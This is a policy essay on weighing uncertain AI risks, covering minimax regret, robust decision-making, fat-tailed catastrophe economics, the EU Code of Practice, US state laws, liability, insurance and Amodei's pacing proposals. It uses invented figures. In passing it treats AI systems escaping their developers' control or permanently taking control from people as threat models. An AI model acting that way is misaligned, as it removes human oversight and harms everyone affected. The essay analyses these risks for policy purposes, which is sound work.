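A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the government would never choose can change which policy it should choose. Suppose an official adds a fourth policy, a complete ban on new AI, which would lose $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion in the three futures. None of the three rules selects the ban. But because the ban loses slightly less than heavy preparation in the severe case, it raises the maximum regret of adaptive preparation from $15 billion to $20 billion, while that of heavy preparation stays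 at $18 billion. Under minimax regret, the government should now switch from adaptive to heavy preparation.

It is often more useful to ask how far the probabilities would have to move to change the decision. If the chance of large disruption stays at 8%, adaptive preparation has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of severe disruption is between about 3% and 47%. An adviser who puts that chance at 5% and one who puts it at 40% should therefore both choose adaptive preparation.

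### Testing a policy until it fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for problems with far more than three futures. Planners using it look for a decision that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them (Parson, Lempert and colleagues, 2019, *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*).

Suppose the invented government leans towards adaptive preparation and could tolerate a loss of $20 billion. Its analysts build a computer model and test the policy in 1,000 futures, which differ in factors such as how fast firms automate, how easily displaced clerks find work, and how quickly the legislature releases money. The policy loses more than $20 billion in 180 of them. Because the analysts chose the futures to cover the possibilities and not to reflect how likely they are, this result does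 not mean that the policy has an 18% chance of failing.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. In this example, 150 of the 180 failures occur when more than 5% of workers lose their jobs within a year and the legislature takes over six months to approve extra money. The government can do little about the speed of automation at that point, but it can fix the legislative delay beforehand.

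So the government revises the policy. The legislature approves a reserve fund now, and officials agree on a signpost, a measurement that gives early notice of which kind of future is arriving. If new unemployment claims by clerical workers rise by half within three months, the fund pays out automatically. When the analysts run the 1,000 futures again, the policy fails in 60 of them, down from 180.

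Planners need probabilities only at the last step, and then only to judge whether a chance is above a threshold. If the fund costs $1 billion in every future and saves $30 billion when both conditions occur, it is worth having as long as the chance of both occurring is above one in 30. People who disagree about the exact probability can often agree that it is above that threshold.

Britain's Environment Agency takes a similar approach to flooding in the Thames estuary. It monitors sea levels and other signs, and can bring forward larger defences if the water rises faster than expected. But planners have decades of notice of rising seas. A signpost for AI has to move early enough for people to act on it, which is a reason to watch wages and hiring before unemployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* recommends that policymakers have the means to act early and scale up quickly,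 and that their rules respond to changing conditions. An early signpost will also cause more false alarms, so it should trigger an action that would be acceptable even if it proved unnecessary.

Parson and colleagues note that planners can use the method when they disagree about goals as well as facts. The analysts could count clerks' losses separately, and might find that the policy protects national income in almost every future but leaves clerks with half their former income in 300 of them. They could also repeat the test with distributional weights at powers of 1 and 2. If the policy passes at both, ministers do not need to decide how much extra weight poorer people's losses deserve.

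The method still requires judgement. Someone has to decide what loss is tolerable and which futures to include. If every policy fails in at least one of those futures, the government also has to choose which failures it would rather risk.

### When the tail takes over

The most extreme futures are the hardest to include because there is no obvious place to stop. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some conditions a cost-benefit analysis never reaches an answer if the analyst keeps adding more extreme and less likely outcomes. He called this result the dismal theorem. The paper is about global warming, but the mathematics applies to any danger with no known upper limit.

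The theorem relies on an extra dollar being worth more to people the poorer they are. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level. The result depends on whether, as disasters get more severe, their probability shrinks faster than the value of a dollar grows. The probabilities here are invented.

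| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, if it shrinks slowly | Value × chance | Chance, if it shrinks quickly | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

If the chance shrinks quickly, the products add up to about 1.1 however many rows the analyst includes. If it shrinks slowly, each new row adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this second result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to secure one more dollar for the future.

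Weitzman expected fat tails, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme, because people have only limited evidence for estimating how widely outcomes vary. If they knew the spread exactly, an extreme disaster might be practically impossible under a bell curve. Because they don't, they must average over all the possible spreads, including much wider ones, and this makes the tail fatter. More data on ordinary outcomes help little, since extreme events hardly ever appear in them. On this argument, a tiny probability matters more when it is speculative, though analysts often leave it out for that reason.

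One way to avoid an infinite answer is to assume that consumption cannot fall below some minimum at which society dies. Weitzman does this but points out that the result then depends on the minimum chosen. In the table, lowering it from a hundredth of today's consumption to a thousandth raises the total from 11 to 111, and nobody knows which minimum is right. He describes the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

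William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty (*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, 2009). In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Real societies would not pay that, and Nordhaus concludes that a realistic analyst should treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

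Nordhaus also argues that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcome, that outcome doesn't affect the choice between policies, however large the loss. Analysts can test whether the tail matters for a particular decision by including rarer and more extreme events and checking whether the decision keeps changing. He imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They plan first for the kind of earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. They can stop when the safe distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200 to 400 to 1,000, the decision depends on the tail. Analysts could easily apply this test to plans for AI.

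Finally, Nordhaus used output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to estimate how fat the tail has been in practice. He found that deep slumps were fairly common in poor countries, but that the probability of a slump fell too quickly with its depth for the theorem to apply at ordinary levels of risk aversion. His estimate for the most extreme slumps, those over 70%, is closer to the point where the theorem would apply and is very uncertain. The data are also weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, because people in these countries could still trade with, borrow from or flee to a functioning outside world.

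Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) had already answered the earlier paper. He cared more about the basic idea than about its mathematical form, and he observed that Nordhaus's own climate models use the very function that Nordhaus criticised for producing extreme results. Nordhaus agrees that tails can matter greatly, and his 2010 list of dangers that deserve attention includes "robotic enslavement". For AI, the dismal theorem is a good reason to distrust any analysis that cuts off the worst cases. It doesn't support any particular policy, because an analyst could find a fat tail for a ban on AI as well as for a race to build it.

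### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones keeps the losses finite by giving life a large but limited value. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and people should stop using AI immediately.

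Even at a 1% risk they should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and the same parameter determines distributional weights.

| Power | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
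|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

How much risk is worth accepting depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If its value is inversely proportional to income (a power of 1), it is worth taking a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to become 55 times richer. If its value is inversely proportional to the square of income (a power of 2), the extra riches soon stop mattering much, and people should accept only a small risk.

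Jones's second model has a single risk, at the moment when people adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Power | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At powers of 2 and 3, even infinite consumption adds little, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. Longer lives add far more. Halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, and years of life are also what people stand to lose in a catastrophe.

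Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the risk people should accept. If AI brings only wealth, people who value the distant future should accept almost no risk, since they would be risking all of it. If AI also lengthens life, the highest acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This figure depends on adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and on treating the risky AI as the only way to get longer lives. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research, and that delay may be best while the risk is still falling.

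He points out that poor people might be more willing to gamble than rich people, because higher consumption would benefit them more. But he assumes everyone shares in the growth. Someone who gained nothing from it, like the child in the earlier example whose family could not get the treatment, would have no reason to accept any risk.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and estimates how much spending on safety is justified. US officials value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. For his main estimate, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy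 is to spend 15.8% of output each year. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones then drew the uncertain figures at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile. His estimate of how well spending reduces the risk has the least support of all his figures. His case for spending 1% is much stronger than his case for 8.1%, which for the United States is over $2 trillion a year. Nobody has shown that safety researchers could use anything close to that much.

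### The case against planning for the worst

People who want governments to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who introduces a technology to show first that it is safe.

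In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every course of action carries some risk. A ban on advanced AI might delay treatments for fatal diseases, let a less careful government take the lead, or leave control of the technology to a few. People who apply the principle usually notice the dangers of the new technology but overlook the dangers of stopping it.

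The same objection applies to maximin, because whoever writes the list of futures can decide which policy it favours. Suppose the invented government's officials add a future in which a hostile rival overtakes any country that slows down. In that future, heavy preparation loses $150 billion, adaptive preparation $30 billion and waiting $5 billion. Heavy preparation now has the largest worst-case loss, and maximin favours adaptive preparation.

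Extreme scenarios can also dominate an expected value calculation. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 million billion future lives counts as 10,000 lives, so a project with almost no chance of success can rank above any hospital if its supporters assume a large enough future population. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley criticise a well-known argument from future generations on similar grounds. The argument would justify preventing catastrophe even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments cannot ask of them. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify the spending.

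In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people in control. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, governments that restricted powerful models to a few licensed companies will have concentrated power and weakened competition for nothing. A few dominant models would also make society more fragile, because one flaw could affect everyone who relied on them.

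Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. An AI that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish a salesman's request from a fraudster's, so they would put the main defences in email systems, browsers and staff training. They would also help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software, require companies to report incidents, and strengthen institutions such as the press. These measures are useful whether AI progresses slowly or quickly, so they appeal to people who disagree about the odds.

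### Losses that nobody can reverse

Resilience helps less against a harm from which nobody can recover. If an AI system permanently takes control from people, good browsers and a free press will not restore it. Much of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore about whether such an outcome is a serious possibility, and whether it would come slowly enough for people to stop it. An unsure government could start with resilience and agree in advance on the signposts that would justify restrictions. It could also give each restriction an expiry date, which would partly address the worry that restrictions entrench a few companies.

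In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein himself suggests that maximin can be reasonable, but only when people cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome of one option is truly catastrophic, and avoiding it would not cost too much or create comparable dangers. These limits answer most of the objections. They exclude the asteroid, because experts can calculate the risk and $10 trillion is too much to pay to avoid a negligible one. They also don't justify heavy preparation in the original policy table, because the country could survive a loss of $40 billion. If severe disruption meant extinction and only heavy preparation could prevent it, $18 billion would be well worth paying.

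Ordinary expected value can also justify caution. Suppose a company has a new AI system that would bring $100 billion if it is safe and do $1,000 billion of damage if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 5%. Launching now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45 billion, so it looks worthwhile. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to $90 billion. But if a year of testing would reveal any danger, the company could cancel an unsafe launch, and the expected value would be 0.95 × 90 = $85.5 billion. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its option value, and it exists only because nobody can undo the launch.

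Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. If the tests revealed nothing, the value of waiting would fall to $35.5 billion and launching now would be better. In this example, the tests need to catch about one unsafe system in five to justify the delay.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who faces this choice repeatedly. People learn about a technology partly by using it more widely, which may do permanent harm, and partly by letting time pass, which postpones the benefits. The company deploying the technology knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. If the company goes slower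 than the cap, it usually does so to keep the option of stopping, and that caution also benefits everyone else.

The guarantee holds even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. It doesn't settle disputes about the danger itself, because the regulator still calculates the speed limit from its own probabilities, and regulators with different beliefs would set different limits.

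*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a different unknown, how much protection a month of safety research provides. Regulators might like to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that leaves a rival no time to catch up. In Gan's example, the final AI system would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, which makes about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows another 12. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

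Nobody can determine the true productivity of safety research, but this method only requires knowing which values the evidence rules out. A company that did safety research first and then repeated its normal development path could keep both promises as long as productivity was at least 21% above that minimum. Computing power grows so fast that the company could catch up later using a smaller share of it. At that level of productivity, one version of the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

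The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures, not a measurement, so the size of the benefit is as disputed as the danger. The required productivity is easier to investigate, because researchers can try to measure how much their methods reduce dangerous behaviour in each new model. Until they can show that this productivity is high enough, a regulator cannot honestly promise both safety and speed. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. AI developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees, because they do not understand their models well enough to prove what the models will never do.

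## Using worst-case analysis to manage AI risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators decide in advance how much risk they will accept, so an estimate above the limit leads to a decision rather than more debate. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI. Developers would model the risks of each new system, independent experts would check their work, and a regulator would compare the results with a fixed limit before allowing a release. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to set the limit, because how much risk a society should tolerate is not a technical question.

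### From an estimate to a decision

In the invented cyberattack example, AI raised the expected loss from $500 million a year to about $2.6 billion. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $1 billion of extra expected loss, a limit called a tolerance threshold. The model is well over this limit, so the company trains it to refuse to help people break into networks, and closes accounts that look like those of attackers. If reviewers agree that these safeguards would bring an attempt's chance of success back from 9% to 5%, the extra loss falls to about $940 million and the regulator can approve the release.

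The approval relies on a forecast of 12 successful attacks a year, so someone has to count the attacks that actually succeed. Three in one month would prove little, since chance alone would produce that about one month in 12. Nine in three months would happen by chance less than once in 200 quarters, so it would be a good reason to think the safeguards had failed. By then the company should already have agreed on a response, such as limiting the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked. Otherwise it will have to decide when customers depend on the product and executives would like to believe the attacks were just bad luck.

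A limit on the average loss can still allow a small chance of ruin, so the regulator might also forbid more than a 0.1% yearly chance of losing over $100 billion. It could also set limits for particular groups. If small public hospitals would bear $900 million of the $940 million, the model would meet the limit on average loss even though nearly all the harm would fall on patients who may have nowhere else to go.

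### Limits on ability and limits on harm

AI companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. For example, a company may promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. This is practical because the company can test for the ability before release without knowing how many people would misuse it. But the harm from that ability depends heavily on whether 1,000 vetted scientists can use the model or anyone can.

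A threshold on ability can stand in for a limit on harm if analysts work out how the two are connected. SaferAI's method does this by asking experts about tasks of increasing difficulty. With invented figures, the answers might look like this:

| Hardest task the AI can reliably do | Extra expected loss each year |
|---|---|
| Write a convincing scam email | $0.1 billion |
| Break into software with a known flaw | $0.4 billion |
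| Adapt a published attack to a new target | $0.9 billion |
| Find an unknown flaw and exploit it | $2.1 billion |

If the limit on added damage is $1 billion, the company needs stronger safeguards before its model can find and exploit unknown flaws. This capability threshold would be out of date if the number of attackers doubled, because a model that could only adapt published attacks would then add $1.8 billion in damage. The company would exceed the limit even though its test results had not changed.

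Aviation has the best-known limit on harm. American and European regulators require each kind of failure that could destroy a large airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators made that the total allowed rate, assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, and divided the total equally among them.

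Manufacturers can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours through test flights, because a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 270 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If a computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in 10,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

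Almost none of this applies to AI. There is no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, since an hour of giving cookery advice and an hour of controlling a power station carry very different risks. AI models have no parts with known failure rates. A second copy of a model also makes a poor backup, because it has the same flaws. If the backup computer failed in half the cases where the main one did, the pair would fail once in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the rate aviation allows. AI models also face attackers who, unlike bad weather, deliberately look for weaknesses.

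A regulator could still borrow the combination of probability limits and firm rules. It might not be able to estimate how often an AI agent will go wrong, but it could require two independent ways of shutting the agent down.

### What the European Code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by using a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

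For the Code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps that a company must complete before putting a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each one.
2. Analyse each risk. The company gathers outside evidence such as incident records, tests the model, models how harm could come about and estimates the risk. It also keeps monitoring the model after release.
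3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company describes this process in a framework, which it must give to the EU's AI Office without redactions within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to define tiers of risk, list the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any before it. The company must review the framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead.

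These duties are close to the methods risk analysts recommend, but the Code lets each company set the important quantities. The scenarios only have to be "appropriate" in number and detail. Each company also writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria use tiers based on what models can do, and the company may add estimates of harm. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, though the AI Office will see both frameworks and can ask why they differ.

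Samwald and colleagues want companies to consider the people their models are likely to affect, and the Code aims to protect fundamental rights. However, a company could complete all four steps without estimating how the harm would be divided between groups, such as rich and poor people.

### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful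 human oversight.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All developers of models covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

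These figures determine which risks a company has to analyse, but each company chooses its own thresholds for how much risk it may run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties and a far smaller share for the leading companies, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

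New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Legislators originally defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but later amended the Act to follow California's definition. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company that follows a lax one might still pass.

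The definition and main duties in California's SB 53 do not require companies to say who would be harmed, and neither do the main duties in New York and Illinois. Suppose an AI acting alone defrauds 100,000 pensioners of $9,000 each. This would not be a catastrophe under California's definition because the losses total $900 million, but it would be if the AI took $1.1 billion from a single investment fund.

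The law's definition of catastrophic risk also omits slow harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law does not focus on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Mass unemployment would not count either, because lost wages are not property damage from a single incident. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover some of the ways officials could use AI to concentrate power. Legislators had good reasons to keep the definition narrow, since companies can analyse a weapon more easily than a labour market. But a company that has already written a scenario could add a paragraph on the likely victims with little extra work.

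### Preparing for harm that nobody prevents

An incident plan sets out who can shut a system down, whom they must tell, and how essential services will continue without it. Such plans are most useful when people have tested them. In June 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. The company rebuilt its network from the one surviving copy of a crucial directory, which was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect. A company that had rehearsed its incident plan would have kept an offline copy.

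A stockpile's usefulness depends on the scenario it was planned for. Britain's reasonable worst case for a pandemic was influenza, and its emergency stock of protective equipment held no surgical gowns when Covid-19 arrived. Planners preparing for an engineered disease know even less about how it would spread, so they should favour equipment that works against many diseases, such as reusable respirators, and factories that can quickly change what they make.

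Hardening infrastructure means making it difficult to break and easy to repair. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives two reasons why so much software is insecure. Companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, partly because other people often bear the cost of an attack. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford a full-time security team to install updates. Barak expects AI to help with both problems by making repairs cheap and giving small organisations an automated security guard. But attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, so governments could pay for protection for the organisations that would otherwise be last to get it.

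When an essential system fails, some people need help within hours. British electricity companies keep a register of customers who depend on medical equipment or would struggle in a power cut for other reasons, so they know whom to contact first. A government could keep similar registers for failures of payment systems or automated benefit offices. It would need to build them beforehand, with people's consent, and keep copies that don't depend on those systems. Workers who lose their jobs also need early support, but mainly in the form of income and retraining.

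### Who pays afterwards

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which should encourage it to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, prefers product liability to having officials approve models. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will have strict product liability rules, under which victims must prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless.

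Amodei thinks liability is necessary but not enough, and he wants regulation as well. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety laws should not protect them from being sued.

For the gravest harms, Amodei has the better argument, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue it if everyone died. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payout is only $0.5 billion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but the company's expected payout by only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

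Liability also works badly for people with the least money. Courts often base compensation on lost earnings, so a low-paid victim may receive less than a high earner for the same injury. A case can take years, and a family like Ben's, with under two weeks of savings, could not wait that long. A clerk whose employer replaces her with AI that works properly usually has nobody to sue.

Insurance can pay sooner, but private insurers struggle with disasters that hit all their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. Its expected claims are $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover them in more than 99% of years. But if all the companies use the same AI model, one flaw could hit them all, and the insurer would need $10 billion.

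| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims each year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Capital the insurer needs | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $16 million | $800 million |
| Premium for each company | $116,000 | $900,000 |

Few companies would pay $900,000 to cover an expected loss of $100,000, so insurers tend to exclude events that would require such high premiums. After the NotPetya cyberattack, several insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won in court, and Lloyd's of London later told its insurers to exclude major state-backed attacks from cyber policies.

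American reactor operators each buy private insurance, and the government requires all of them to contribute if one accident costs more than that insurance covers. This provides about $16 billion in total, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs beyond that. AI companies could form a similar pool, but there are far fewer leading AI companies than reactors, and one disaster could weaken them all. The public would end up covering the largest losses, which is a good reason for it to have a say in what risks those companies take.

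### Restricting AI without handing power to a few

Keeping powerful AI away from attackers usually means keeping it away from other people too, which Barak sees as a central conflict in planning for AI. If only governments and a few trusted companies can use the best models, terrorists will find it harder to get help from them. But those governments and companies will then have abilities that courts, journalists and opposition parties lack. Wide access reduces that imbalance but makes misuse easier.

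Barak imagines a scenario in which restricting access to AI leads to catastrophe. After terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, the American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use. The best AI is available only to its developers and the security services. Rumours spread about what it can do, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one country believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

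Barak would strike the balance differently for different dangers. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, so he wants to spread it widely. He is less sure that defenders will have the advantage with biological weapons. He supports making models refuse dangerous biological requests, but mainly to allow time for other defences, such as screening DNA orders, because freely available models will eventually provide the same information. Barak has an interest in wide access because he works for a company that sells access to AI, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound.

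Planners can test a measure by estimating its effect on both dangers. In this invented example, the figures are the chances of each kind of catastrophe over ten years:

| Policy | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 2% | 2% |
| Only the government and a few companies use the best models | 1% | 4% |
| Everyone may use them, but they refuse dangerous biological requests | 1.3% | 2.1% |
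| Everyone may use them, and DNA companies screen orders | 1.4% | 2% |
| Refusals and screening together | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Refusals and screening together leave a lower chance of both misuse and concentrated power than the broad restriction does, so choosing between these options doesn't require deciding which catastrophe is worse. Compared with screening alone, adding refusals cuts the chance of misuse by 0.5 percentage points but raises the chance of concentrated power by 0.1 percentage points. Adding them is therefore worthwhile unless concentrated power is more than five times as bad as misuse.

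When nobody can estimate such figures, planners can still ask who would control a measure, whether it expires, and what a ruler with bad intentions could do with it. These questions apply to monitoring, which Barak observes could deter spies from using American models. A spy who risks only a refusal has little to lose by trying, but one who risks detection could expose his whole operation. Detection, however, requires companies to keep and examine private conversations. Barak proposes that only AI monitors read them, under strict rules about what they may report. This would protect against both spies and malicious rulers only if officials could not secretly change the rules to search for dissidents.

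### Pacing the leading companies

At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, an arrangement that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares to bank supervision. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

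The other proposal would require a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. This is meant to stop AI from building ever more powerful successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

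In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to test whether waiting periods would achieve this. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn, but much shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland reached similar figures using the same model of AI progress, so the two estimates are not independent. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and would stop altogether. A few months could still be useful if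 evaluators used them to find a dangerous flaw.

Amodei also wants to block models that have certain abilities but lack matching safeguards. He now prefers this to capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, because blocking models this way rewards companies for improving safety. Lifland prefers the cap. Officials can measure computing power, but the science is not yet good enough for them to reliably judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Lifland nonetheless wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

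Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $20 million compliance bill would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but 4% if it were $500 million. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws protect smaller companies but give growing ones a reason to stay just below the line. The thresholds also leave a gap, since people can download small models and remove their safeguards, as safety advocates point out.

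The objection is much stronger for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a similar amount at any company, so they favour the largest. A waiting period mainly holds back whichever company is ahead and gives its rivals time to catch up. A complete pause in training would instead keep that company ahead. Barak compares such a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which confirmed the advantage of countries that had already tested a bomb.

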